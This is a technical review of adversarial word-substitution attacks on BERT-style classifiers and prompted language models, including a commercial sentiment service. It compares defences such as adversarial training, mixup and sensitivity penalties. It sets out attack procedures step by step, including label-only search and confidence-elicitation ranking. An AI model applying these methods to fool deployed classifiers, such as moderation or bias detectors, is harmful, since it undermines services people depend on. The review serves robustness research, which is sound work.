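Hauser and colleagues counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in BERT's fine-tuning data. They also checked whether each word was most typical of the text's true class, meaning it made up a larger share of the words in that class than in any other.

| Dataset | Attack | Median occurrences, original word | Median occurrences, substitute | Typical of true class, original word | Typical of true class, substitute |
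|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67% | 25% |
| AG News | PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| AG News | BERT-ATTACK | 585 | 344 | 66% | 23% |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 73% | 45% |
| Yelp | PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 75% | 34% |
| Yelp | BERT-ATTACK | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75% | 36% |

AG News has 120,000 training texts, so a word that occurs 18 times appears in at most about one in 6,700 of them. BERT had very little chance to learn during fine-tuning which topic such a word belongs to.

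The class figures need a baseline. AG News has four classes, so a word with no leaning at all would be most typical of the true class about 25% of the time. TextFooler's substitutes are almost exactly at that level. On average they remove evidence for the true class without pointing clearly away from it. PWWS's substitutes, at 16%, do tend to point elsewhere. On Yelp, which has two classes, the baseline is 50%, and again PWWS is further below it than TextFooler. (Words that never occur in the training data have no typical class. If they count as misses, the substitutes are a little less misleading than the table suggests.)

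An attack doesn't need rare words to succeed. BERT-ATTACK takes its candidates from BERT's predictions, and its substitutes on Yelp were nearly as common as the words they replaced, yet it succeeded on 93.5% of the reviews. But it sets no minimum similarity between a word and its substitute, so it can choose a common word with a different meaning. Hauser and colleagues suspect that attacks restricted to more similar words have to rely on words unfamiliar to the model.

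### What a word-counting classifier would do

Swaps like these would fool even a classifier that ignores word order and only counts words. The simplest classifier of this kind is called naive Bayes. It compares the true label $y$ with a rival $y'$ by multiplying one ratio per word:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y' \mid x)} = \frac{P(y)}{P(y')} \prod_{i=1}^{n} r(w_i), \qquad r(w) = \frac{P(w \mid y)}{P(w \mid y')}.$$

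The ratio $r(w)$ is the word $w$'s share of all words in class $y$ divided by its share in class $y'$. Replacing $w$ with $w'$ multiplies the odds by $r(w')/r(w)$, whatever the rest of the text contains.

In the original PWWS experiments, replacing "funny" with "laughable" fooled a network. This illustration uses invented counts and assumes that both classes contain equally many words. If "funny" occurs 300 times in positive reviews and 100 times in negative ones, its ratio is 3. If "laughable" occurs 2 times in positive reviews and 8 times in negative ones, its ratio is 0.25. A review with a 0.90 probability of being positive has odds of 9 to 1. The swap divides those odds by 12, to 0.75 to 1. The probability falls to 0.43, which changes the label.

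A substitute that the classifier has never seen would have a ratio of 1, assuming the classifier ignores unknown words. The odds would fall from 9 to 3, and the probability to 0.75. One such swap wouldn't change the label, but three would. Neutral words can therefore change the label if the attack makes enough swaps, though words from the wrong class need fewer.

Rare words are also more likely to be associated with the wrong class by chance. Suppose a word has no real connection with either of two equally large classes. If it occurs four times in training, the chance that all four occurrences are in the wrong class is 1 in 16. Among ten such words, the chance that at least one occurs only in the wrong class is 48%. For a word with 700 occurrences, this is practically impossible. An attack that tries dozens of rare candidates and keeps the most damaging one will therefore tend to pick words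 with these chance associations. The rarity of the substitutes may partly explain their association with other classes.

BERT uses context rather than just counting words, and many of the substitutes appeared in its 3.3 billion words of pretraining text, so it may have learned something about a word that is rare in the fine-tuning data. But it learned which sentiment or topic label to assign only from the labelled texts, where the substitutes hardly occur.

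### Rarity alone does little damage

If unfamiliar words were enough to confuse a classifier, any rare synonym should work. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared PWWS with other attacks that used WordNet synonyms, on 2,000 IMDB reviews. One replaced random words with random synonyms. Another also chose words at random, but picked the synonym that changed the classifier's confidence most. The target was RoBERTa, which had 93.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set. The researchers published word frequencies in the training set as average logarithms, which are converted here into approximate counts.

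| Attack | Typical frequency, replaced word | Typical frequency, substitute | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random synonym | 2,000 | 30 | 87.3% |
| Random word, most damaging synonym | 2,000 | 37 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | 990 | 81 | 41.0% |

The random synonyms were the rarest, and RoBERTa still classified most of the reviews correctly. Choosing the most damaging synonym instead lowered its accuracy by another 46 points, although those synonyms were about as rare. The damage evidently depends on which rare word the attack picks. A large supply of rare words probably helps the attack mainly because it contains more words that cause errors.

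Random synonyms lowered the accuracy of the older networks more than RoBERTa's. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.0% for a convolutional network and from 83.1% to 64.7% for an LSTM. Those two networks had a fixed vocabulary that lacked some of the substitutes. RoBERTa's smaller drop suggests that pretraining helps a classifier handle words missing from its labelled data.

Some of the frequency gap comes from words that never occur in the training data. Leaving them out cut the gap for PWWS from 0.9 standard deviations to 0.4 on short film-review sentences, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on full IMDB reviews.

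Mozes and colleagues also tried to remove the frequency difference by allowing only substitutes as common as the original words. This weakened the attacks substantially, but they attributed this to the rule leaving fewer candidates. A fairer test of the rare-word explanation would compare the rule with an equally small candidate set chosen without regard to frequency.

### Swaps that fool one copy of a model

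Two classifiers trained on the same data should share any weakness that comes only from the data's word counts. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT several times, changing only the random seed. They attacked one copy with TextFooler and gave the altered texts to another.

| Dataset | Second copy, unaltered texts | Second copy, texts altered to fool the first copy | Second copy, attacked afresh |
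|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.1% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | 96.7% | 76.6% | 1.6% |

The first copy's accuracy had fallen to 5.7% on SST-2 and 3.5% on IMDB. The same texts lowered the second copy's accuracy by about half as much on SST-2 and about a fifth as much on IMDB. The second copy was just as easy to fool, but often with different words.

This limits how much of the attacks' success simple word counts can explain. They could still be part of the explanation, because TextFooler's finished texts are often only just across the first copy's decision boundary, so swaps that are nearly as harmful to the second copy may leave its label unchanged. Shared word statistics may account for most of the shift toward the wrong label, while small differences between the copies determine whether the label changes.

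### Reliance on cue words

In 2019 there was already good evidence that BERT could score highly by relying on single words. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model gets a claim and a reason, and must choose which of two "warrants", or linking assumptions, makes the argument work. BERT's best run scored 77%. When trained on the warrants alone, BERT still scored 71% in its best run, and its average score fell only from 67.1% to 65.6%.

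A model given only the warrants can't be judging the argument, so it must have found statistical cues. According to *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020), the strongest cue was the word "not". Reliance on "not" is a poor explanation for TextFooler's success, though, because TextFooler never replaces stop words, and "not" is on its list. Its attacks can succeed only if the classifier depends on other words.

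*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates cues that exist in a dataset from cues that a model uses. A language model proposed surface patterns in MultiNLI's sentence pairs, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and the study kept ten that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edited each pattern out of sample pairs while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier depended on the pattern. In a manual check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label.

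BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The patterns included three kinds of word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which made BERT more likely to predict entailment. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis had about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but editing this pattern out made no reliable difference to either model's predictions.

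If BERT relies on word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, that could help TextFooler, which changes only the hypothesis. If both sentences contain "child", replacing it with "youngster" in the hypothesis removes an overlapping word. But this can explain only attacks on pairs that BERT had correctly labelled as entailment. Entailment pairs make up about a third of SNLI, and TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 4%, so it must have succeeded on nearly all the neutral and contradictory pairs as well.

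Ravuru and Srivastava found no harmful reliance on word patterns in sentiment classification. They tested five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, all strongly associated with one label. Editing them out while keeping the sentiment changed BERT's probability for that label by less than one percentage point on average. They point out that sentiment words are what the task is about, so relying on them isn't a shortcut.

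That result comes from one training run and concerns average effects, but it suggests that BERT usually copes when a language model rewords a review without trying to fool the classifier. TextFooler, by contrast, searches for the few edits that BERT gets wrong, and many of its candidate synonyms are poor. A classifier can therefore be highly vulnerable to a search even if ordinary rewording has little effect on it.

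### Adding stored examples to the training data

Retraining is a more direct test. If the attacks work because the classifier doesn't know the substitutes, training it on texts that contain them should make the attacks less effective.

The PWWS and TextFooler papers both report gains from adding altered texts to the training data. The PWWS paper added up to 4,000 altered IMDB reviews to a convolutional network's training data, and the network's accuracy on altered test reviews rose as more were added. But Si and colleagues list this among the experiments that tested a retrained model on a fixed set of altered texts. Such tests are too easy, since their second copy of BERT scored 76.6% on a fixed set without any training on altered texts. A new training run could therefore explain part of the gain, but not why accuracy kept rising as more altered reviews were added.

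TextFooler's inventors collected altered training texts that had fooled BERT, added them to the training data under their original labels and retrained BERT. They then attacked the retrained model afresh, which is the harder test. On MR, its accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words TextFooler had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%. On SNLI, accuracy after the attack rose from 4.0% to 8.3%.

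Morris and colleagues repeated the MR experiment with five random seeds, adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 reviews, and found no significant change. The 825 examples from their stricter attack, TFAdjusted, didn't help either. The retrained models differed a lot from seed to seed, and even from one pass through the data to the next. Morris and colleagues suggest that the original TextFooler result may have come from training a single model of each kind and happening to get a more robust one the second time.

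The figures from Si and colleagues make this plausible. Under PWWS, three copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seeds had accuracies of 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2% on IMDB. Under TextFooler, the three copies' accuracies on SST-2 ranged from 3.3% to 9.3%. A seven-point gain from one retrained model is therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of the random seed.

Training on stored examples sometimes helps. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their entire AG News training set and added 103,026 altered texts to it. The attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% against the retrained BERT. But when they did the same with 179,335 altered Yelp reviews, the success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%.

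They suspect that the Yelp examples were less useful for training because the reviews were easier to attack. TextFooler changed only 16% of the words in the average Yelp example, compared with 24% for AG News. A model that learns to resist one or two changed words will still fail when the attacker changes a third word.

Si and colleagues found a similar contrast for RoBERTa. Stored examples raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 25.5% to 44.6% on AG News, but only from 6.4% to 12.5% on IMDB. BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 1.6% to 3.1%. In these experiments, stored examples clearly helped on news topics but helped little or not at all on sentiment.

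### Random swaps and fresh examples

A stored example shows the model one combination of words that fooled an earlier copy. After retraining, the attacker can search for another among an enormous number of combinations. Hauser and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs less computation and produces far more variety, without running any attacks during training. For each batch of training texts, they used gradients to select the most important words, up to 40% of the text, and left out the stop words. They replaced each selected word with a random neighbour in the counter-fitted embeddings, favouring less similar neighbours, and trained on the original and altered texts together.

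They compared this with stored examples and with a faster attack that generated new examples throughout training. The table shows TextFooler's success rate against each model and the time it took to prepare and train the model.

| Training | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp | Hours, AG News | Hours, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 90.5% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stored TextFooler examples | 56.2% | 95.1% | 45 | 57 |
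| New examples during training | 34.5% | 59.5% | 160 | 108 |
| Random swaps | 52.4% | 29.8% | 5.6 | 9.1 |

Random swaps cut the attacks' success rate by a third on AG News and by two-thirds on Yelp, while ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. Training on new attack examples cut the success rate further on AG News but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. On Yelp, it cut the success rate less than random swaps did, though the researchers stopped after five passes through the data because training required so much computation.

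The amount of variety differs greatly between these methods. With random swaps, BERT went through AG News twelve times and saw new substitutes each time. That makes about 1.4 million altered texts with up to 17 changed words each, or as many as 25 million swaps. The stored AG News examples contain about one million swaps, and BERT went through them only twice. (The extra training may have helped in its own right, since the ordinary model also made only two passes.)

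Hauser and colleagues also drew the random swaps from TextFooler's embeddings, using its minimum word similarity of 0.5, so BERT was trained on the same candidate words that TextFooler would later try. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) shows that this matters. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on new examples from a stricter attack. Their method, A2T, ranks words by gradient, takes candidates from the counter-fitted embeddings and applies tight similarity rules. After one ordinary pass through the data, they made three more, generating new examples equal to 20% of the training set before each one. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after this training, averaged over three runs.

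| Dataset | A2T's own attack | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% / 12.7% | 85.0% / 66.0% | 87.5% / 70.9% |
| MR | 20.9% / 13.2% | 91.6% / 90.6% | 82.1% / 80.4% |
| Yelp | 25.4% / 11.5% | 55.9% / 57.9% | 67.9% / 65.4% |
| SNLI | 53.3% / 15.6% | 97.5% / 92.2% | 98.5% / 97.5% |

BERT became much better at resisting the attack it had trained on, but outside IMDB, TextFooler and PWWS succeeded nearly as often as before. Success rates fell in most of Yoo and Qi's comparisons, as they emphasise, though many fell by only one to five points.

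A likely reason for this pattern is that A2T's strict rules excluded most of the loose swaps that TextFooler and PWWS depend on, so BERT wasn't trained on them. The amount of data can't explain it. SNLI has 550,000 training pairs, so BERT saw about 330,000 new examples, far more than the 12,000 for IMDB, but the improvement against TextFooler was much smaller. New examples alone aren't sufficient either, because A2T generated them before every adversarial pass. It is unclear why the improvement was larger on IMDB.

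Yoo and Qi's results are another example of how misleading a fixed test set can be. Their retrained BERT correctly classified 94.0% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary model. But when TextFooler generated new attacks against the retrained model, it still succeeded 66.0% of the time.

Training on bad substitutes can make a classifier easier to attack or less accurate. Yoo and Qi tried a second version that took its candidates from BERT's predictions, which often fit the sentence but change its meaning. The altered texts kept their old labels, so some of those labels were presumably wrong. On Yelp, this training raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%, and on SNLI it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 90.3% to 87.9%.

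Training with random swaps also helped against attacks that used better substitutes, which suggests that it did more than prepare BERT for nonsensical ones. Hauser and colleagues trained BERT with random swaps at the same word-similarity threshold as the strictest version of TextFooler they tried. This cut the attack's success rate from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp and from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News.

### What the training changes

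These gains support the idea that the substitutes' statistics matter, but they don't show whether rarity or class association is the main cause, because training on swaps changes both. In the word-counting example, "laughable" occurred 2 times in positive reviews and 8 times in negative ones. Suppose the training adds copies of 30 positive and 10 negative reviews, with "funny" replaced by "laughable". "Laughable" now occurs 32 times in positive reviews and 18 times in negative ones. It is more common, and its ratio of positive to negative occurrences has risen from 0.25 to 1.78, so it now counts as a positive word. Replacing "funny" with "laughable" would then lower the positive probability only from 0.90 to 0.84.

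Researchers could separate the two causes by inserting the rare words at random into training texts of every class. The model would then be trained on the words without learning to associate them with a particular class. None of these experiments included this test.

Some defences raise accuracy under attack without showing the classifier any substitutes, which suggests that unfamiliar words aren't the whole problem. In a method called mixup, Si and colleagues blend the network's internal representations of two texts, $h_i$ and $h_j$, and blend their labels in the same proportion:

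$$\hat{h} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

For example, a blend of 70% of a positive review and 30% of a negative one gets the label "70% positive". This encourages the prediction to change gradually between examples. The table shows accuracy after fresh attacks on 488 IMDB reviews, for the version of mixup that blends one representation of each whole text.

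| Training | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.2% | 1.6% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Stored examples | 25.8% | 3.1% | 24.8% | 12.5% |
| Mixup only | 32.0% | 2.7% | 41.4% | 22.3% |
| Both | 60.9% | 17.4% | 55.1% | 49.2% |

Mixup alone helped RoBERTa more than stored examples did, but it did little for BERT against TextFooler. Some of the smaller differences could come from changing the random seed. Combining mixup with stored examples worked much better than using either alone, probably because the blended examples fill in some of the space between the stored ones.

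The largest reported gain comes from penalising sensitivity directly. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes a training method that computes a bound $M_{ij}$ on how strongly each input number $j$ can affect each output number $i$ of a network layer. It adds the sum of these bounds to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$:

$$L = (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}.$$

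The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and stability. A synonym swap changes a word's embedding, so a less sensitive network's output should change less, even if the new word never appeared in training. On 500 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 90.6% with this method, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT and 19.0% for the mixup method of Si and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 92.1%.

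If that result holds up, much of BERT's weakness on IMDB came from how sharply the classifier reacts to changed embeddings, and less from gaps in its vocabulary. But the derivation covers convolutional, recurrent and state-space networks, with BERT supplying the embeddings for some of them, so the 90.6% may partly reflect a different architecture. With the same penalty, a state-space network, which processes text through a running state, reached only 52.6% accuracy under TextFooler. TextFooler also uses small changes in probability to choose swaps. If the penalty makes those changes too small to guide the search, harmful swaps may still exist that a greedy attack no longer finds.

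## Tests against deployed services and larger language models

PWWS and TextFooler rely on small changes in the classifier's output probabilities, which an attacker can't see if a service returns only a label. Deployed services may also limit queries, rewrite each text before classifying it, or run a much larger model than BERT.

### Why a bare label breaks the ranking

Without probabilities, the attacker can only record whether the label is still correct. If $f(x)$ is the label that the classifier returns, the deletion score becomes

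$$D_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x_{\setminus i}) = y, \\ 1 & \text{if } f(x_{\setminus i}) \neq y. \end{cases}$$

Most single deletions leave the label unchanged, so nearly every word scores 0 and the order among the tied words is arbitrary.

The replacement step also fails. When a swap doesn't change the label, TextFooler keeps it only if it lowers the true label's probability. If that probability is unavailable, no such swap passes the test, so TextFooler never builds up a combination. In PWWS, the largest measured drop in probability from a synonym is 0 for almost every word, and it stays 0 when multiplied by the saliency weight. PWWS could still insert substitutes, but it would have no basis for choosing or ordering them.

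### Starting from a text that already fools the model

The label is more informative near the decision boundary, where one word can change it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *TextHacker*, therefore start with a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong, and work back towards the original:

1. Replace words at random with one of their four nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, until the label changes.
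2. Pick up to five of the changed words, favouring those that seem unimportant so far. Restore the original words or try other substitutes.
3. Submit the result. If the classifier is still wrong, keep the new text and lower the importance of those positions. If the label is correct again, go back to the previous text and raise their importance.
4. Repeat this, sometimes mixing two successful texts, until the queries run out. Return the version with the fewest changed words.

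Suppose an attack changes "A charming and funny film" to "A delightful and laughable movie", which the classifier labels negative. The label stays negative when "film" is restored, so that swap was unnecessary, but restoring "funny" makes the label positive again, so that swap is necessary.

With up to 2,000 queries per text, TextHacker fooled BERT on 81.5% of IMDB reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Without the importance scores, it succeeded on 79.6% and changed 6.2%. When the attack had plenty of queries, the main benefit of knowing which words matter was fewer changed words, as in the experiments on deletion order.

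### A test on a commercial service

TextBugger was designed in 2018 for use against real-world services, but most of its edits are misspellings, so it provides little evidence about synonym swaps. Yu and colleagues tested word swaps on Amazon's sentiment-analysis service, using only the labels it returned. Because of the cost, they attacked just 20 IMDB reviews, with a limit of 2,000 queries each.

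TextHacker succeeded on 15 of the 20 reviews (75%), changing 3.1% of the words and taking 5.7 minutes per attack on average. Two other label-only attacks each succeeded on 13 (65%). The sample is too small to rank the attacks, as the 95% confidence interval for TextHacker's success rate runs from about 51% to 91%. The test does show that an attacker without access to probabilities could fool a commercial classifier in 2022 by swapping words. Amazon may have changed the model since then.

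### When queries run out

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measured how query limits affect TextFooler when it still has access to BERT's probabilities. They compared TextFooler with their own attack, LBA, which uses only labels. Like TextHacker, LBA swaps words at random until the label changes and then repairs the text. To save queries, it estimates how promising each further change is and usually submits only the better ones.

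| Dataset | Query limit | TextFooler, success | TextFooler, words changed | LBA, success | LBA, words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 14.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 6.3% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| AG News | 300 | 55.9% | 14.4% | 87.7% | 12.7% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Yelp | 600 | 80.1% | 8.3% | 99.6% | 6.6% |
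| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 5.4% | 93.3% | 3.7% |

Tight query limits hurt TextFooler badly because it uses queries to rank the words before it tries any substitutions. With a limit of 50 queries and a 20-word review, the ranking takes about 20, and the remaining 30 may not be enough to test the candidates for even two words.

Surprisingly, an attack with less information does much better. One reason is that changing many words at once quickly produces a wrong label. Another is that LBA's random start filters substitutes only by part of speech, while TextFooler also checks similarity. The table therefore reflects differences in these rules as well as in search methods.

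Many of LBA's successes on short reviews also seem to have changed the sentiment. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the texts from the runs with the lowest limits. It gave the original label to 66% of LBA's altered MR snippets, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones. On IMDB, the figures were 91.9% and 93.3%. Ten volunteers judged texts from runs with somewhat higher limits and chose the original label for 70.4% of the MR texts and 90.6% of the IMDB texts.

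### Translating the text first

A service can also rewrite a text before classifying it, for instance by translating it into another language and back. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, did this with Spanish, German and French on film reviews that six attacks, including PWWS and TextFooler, had altered to fool BERT.

On average, over 66% of the examples stopped working in at least one of the three languages. TextFooler's examples failed most often, followed by PWWS's, then those from BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions. Many examples probably failed because the attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which is also why the examples transfer poorly to other models.

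The 66% includes every example defeated by at least one of the three translations, so it overstates how well a single translation works. After translation through one language, 51% to 52% of TextFooler's examples still fooled BERT, depending on the language. A service using this defence would also have to accept any errors that translation causes on ordinary texts.

Attackers who expect the text to be translated can prepare for it. Bhandari and Chen added a step that accepts an altered text only if it still fools BERT after translation through every chosen language. With this step, TextFooler succeeded 70.7% as often as without it on short film reviews and 60.0% as often on Yelp. For PWWS, the figures were 69.4% and 68.8%. On the short reviews, the share of words changed rose from 16.1% to 19.3% for TextFooler and from 11.6% to 15.2% for PWWS. Of the TextFooler examples prepared for two of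 the languages, 67% to 74% also fooled BERT after translation through the third.

### Larger models that reveal their probabilities

Wang and Lin noted in January 2025 that research on these attacks still concentrates on BERT and similar models. The larger models in the experiments below range from GPT-2 (2019) to versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025. Neither these results nor the 2019 figures for BERT show how well newer models resist word swaps.

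In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) ran TextFooler on models they had fine-tuned to detect gender bias, political bias and hate speech, with 600 training examples per task. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacks, averaged over TextFooler and A2T, a stricter attack by Yoo and Qi. TextFooler alone would probably have lowered accuracy further.

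| Model | Parameters | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 76.8% / 43.3% | 69.0% / 36.6% | 77.5% / 39.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 82.5% / 40.6% | 68.3% / 32.3% | 83.3% / 46.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 78.8% / 33.5% | 70.3% / 22.6% | 76.5% / 43.9% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 80.3% / 39.0% | 74.5% / 30.8% | 83.3% / 50.3% |

Models 14 to 25 times the size of BERT were no harder to fool. The average attack success rate was 47% for BERT and between 49% and 56% for the three larger models. However, Turbal and colleagues trained the larger models differently, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. They call larger models more resilient because training on a related task first increased the success rate less for them, not because the rate was lower to begin with.

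Belde and colleagues attacked Llama 3 with a combination of the two 2019 methods, which ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and replaces them with WordNet synonyms, as PWWS does. The attack had access to the model's probabilities and could change any number of words. On IMDB, it succeeded on 98% of reviews, lowering accuracy from 92% to about 2%. It took 430 queries per success and changed 7% of the words. The figures for DistilBERT were almost the same, so Llama 3 was practically no harder to fool.

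On AG News, the attack cut Llama 3's accuracy from 96% to about 32%. Its success rate was 67%, compared with 73% against DistilBERT. It changed 28% of the words in the news items given to Llama 3, and no similarity rule restricted the swaps, so many of those texts may have changed meaning.

### Prompted models that return only a label

A user can ask a language model to classify a text without fine-tuning it. Guo and colleagues used LBA to attack three models set up this way, relying only on the labels the models returned. With at most 200 queries per Yelp review, the success rate was 63% against Llama 2, 75% against Vicuna and 51% against a model they call GPT-4o, compared with 97% against BERT. (They give the third model's full name as GPT-4o-mini-tts, which is a text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model produced the labels.) LBA also had to change more words, 12.9% for Llama 2,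 9.8% for Vicuna and 22.3% for the third model, compared with 8.2% for BERT.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a success. TextHoaxer, one of the label-only attacks in that comparison, succeeded on about 89% of MR snippets against Llama 2. In *Confidence Elicitation* by Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), the same attack succeeded on 8% of similar film-review sentences against Llama 3. The two studies tested different models, but they also defined success differently. Formento and colleagues counted only altered texts that met a minimum similarity of 0.84, while Guo and colleagues measured similarity but set no minimum.

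### Asking the model how sure it is

Formento and colleagues replace the hidden probabilities with estimates based on the model's stated confidence. They ask the model for up to 20 guesses at the label, then ask it to rate its confidence in each guess from "highest" to "lowest". Each guess adds points to its label: five for "highest", four for "high" and so on down to one. A label's share of the total points serves as its probability.

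Suppose the model makes three positive guesses, rated "highest", "high" and "medium", and one negative guess, rated "low". Leaving aside small constants in the formula, the positive label has 12 of 14 points, a share of 0.86. If a swap changes the ratings so that the positive guesses earn 8 points and the negative one 4, the share falls to 0.67. The label is still positive, but the attacker knows the swap helped.

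Their attack chooses and checks substitutes much as TextFooler does, but keeps the swaps that lower the model's stated confidence. The basic version picks at most five words at random. A second version first ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the stated confidence. They tested both versions on film-review sentences, news topics and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some reasoning.

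| Model | Dataset | Accuracy before | After, random order | After, deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SST-2 | 90.8% | 72.7% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | AG News | 62.0% | 43.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 32.7% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | SST-2 | 88.1% | 71.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | AG News | 65.9% | 40.8% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | StrategyQA | 58.9% | 36.2% | 33.0% |

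Stated confidence was informative enough to rank words, since deletion order lowered accuracy more than random order in five of the six cases. Against Llama 3 on SST-2, deletion order raised the success rate from 19.7% to 28.3%, but also raised the average number of queries per success from 26 to 36. Even in random order, the attack succeeded more often than two label-only attacks in all six cases.

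The attack's success rate against Llama 3 on StrategyQA fell from 45.7% to 25.9% when the prompt called for a less detailed answer, with only one guess and a single number between 0 and 1. The StrategyQA results are the hardest to interpret because the models scored only about 60% before the attack, and guessing would give about 50%.

The swaps have familiar problems with grammar and meaning. Llama 3 changed its answer from positive to negative when "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women". In a sports headline, "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" became "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", where "senorita" is a synonym for the title "Miss" rather than the verb.

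The random-order attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against Llama 3. With up to 20 synonyms per word, its success rates against GPT-4o were 14.6% on SST-2, 9.2% on AG News and 29.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 25.9%, 24.6% and 60.0% against Llama 3. The samples were small, apparently about 100 texts each. Formento and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's larger scale, but the two models also differ in their training.

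A stronger version of the attack used deletion ranking, tried up to 50 synonyms per word and, on two of the datasets, could change more words. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 68% on SST-2, from 88% to 75% on AG News and from 68% to 43% on StrategyQA. Successful attacks took an average of 108, 412 and 40 queries, respectively. Since several settings changed at once, these results don't show how much the ranking contributed.

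Formento and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, close to zero for the main experiments. At a temperature of 0.7, the random-order attack's success rate rose from 19.7% to 35.8% for Llama 3 on SST-2 and from 38.3% to 78.4% for Mistral on AG News. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because an attack that stops at the first wrong answer can count a random error as a success even if the word swap didn't cause it. If a model gave a wrong label 2% of the time regardless of the wording, 40 independent queries would produce at least one wrong label 55% of the time. To rule this out, researchers would have to resubmit each successful text several times and compare its error rate with the original's.
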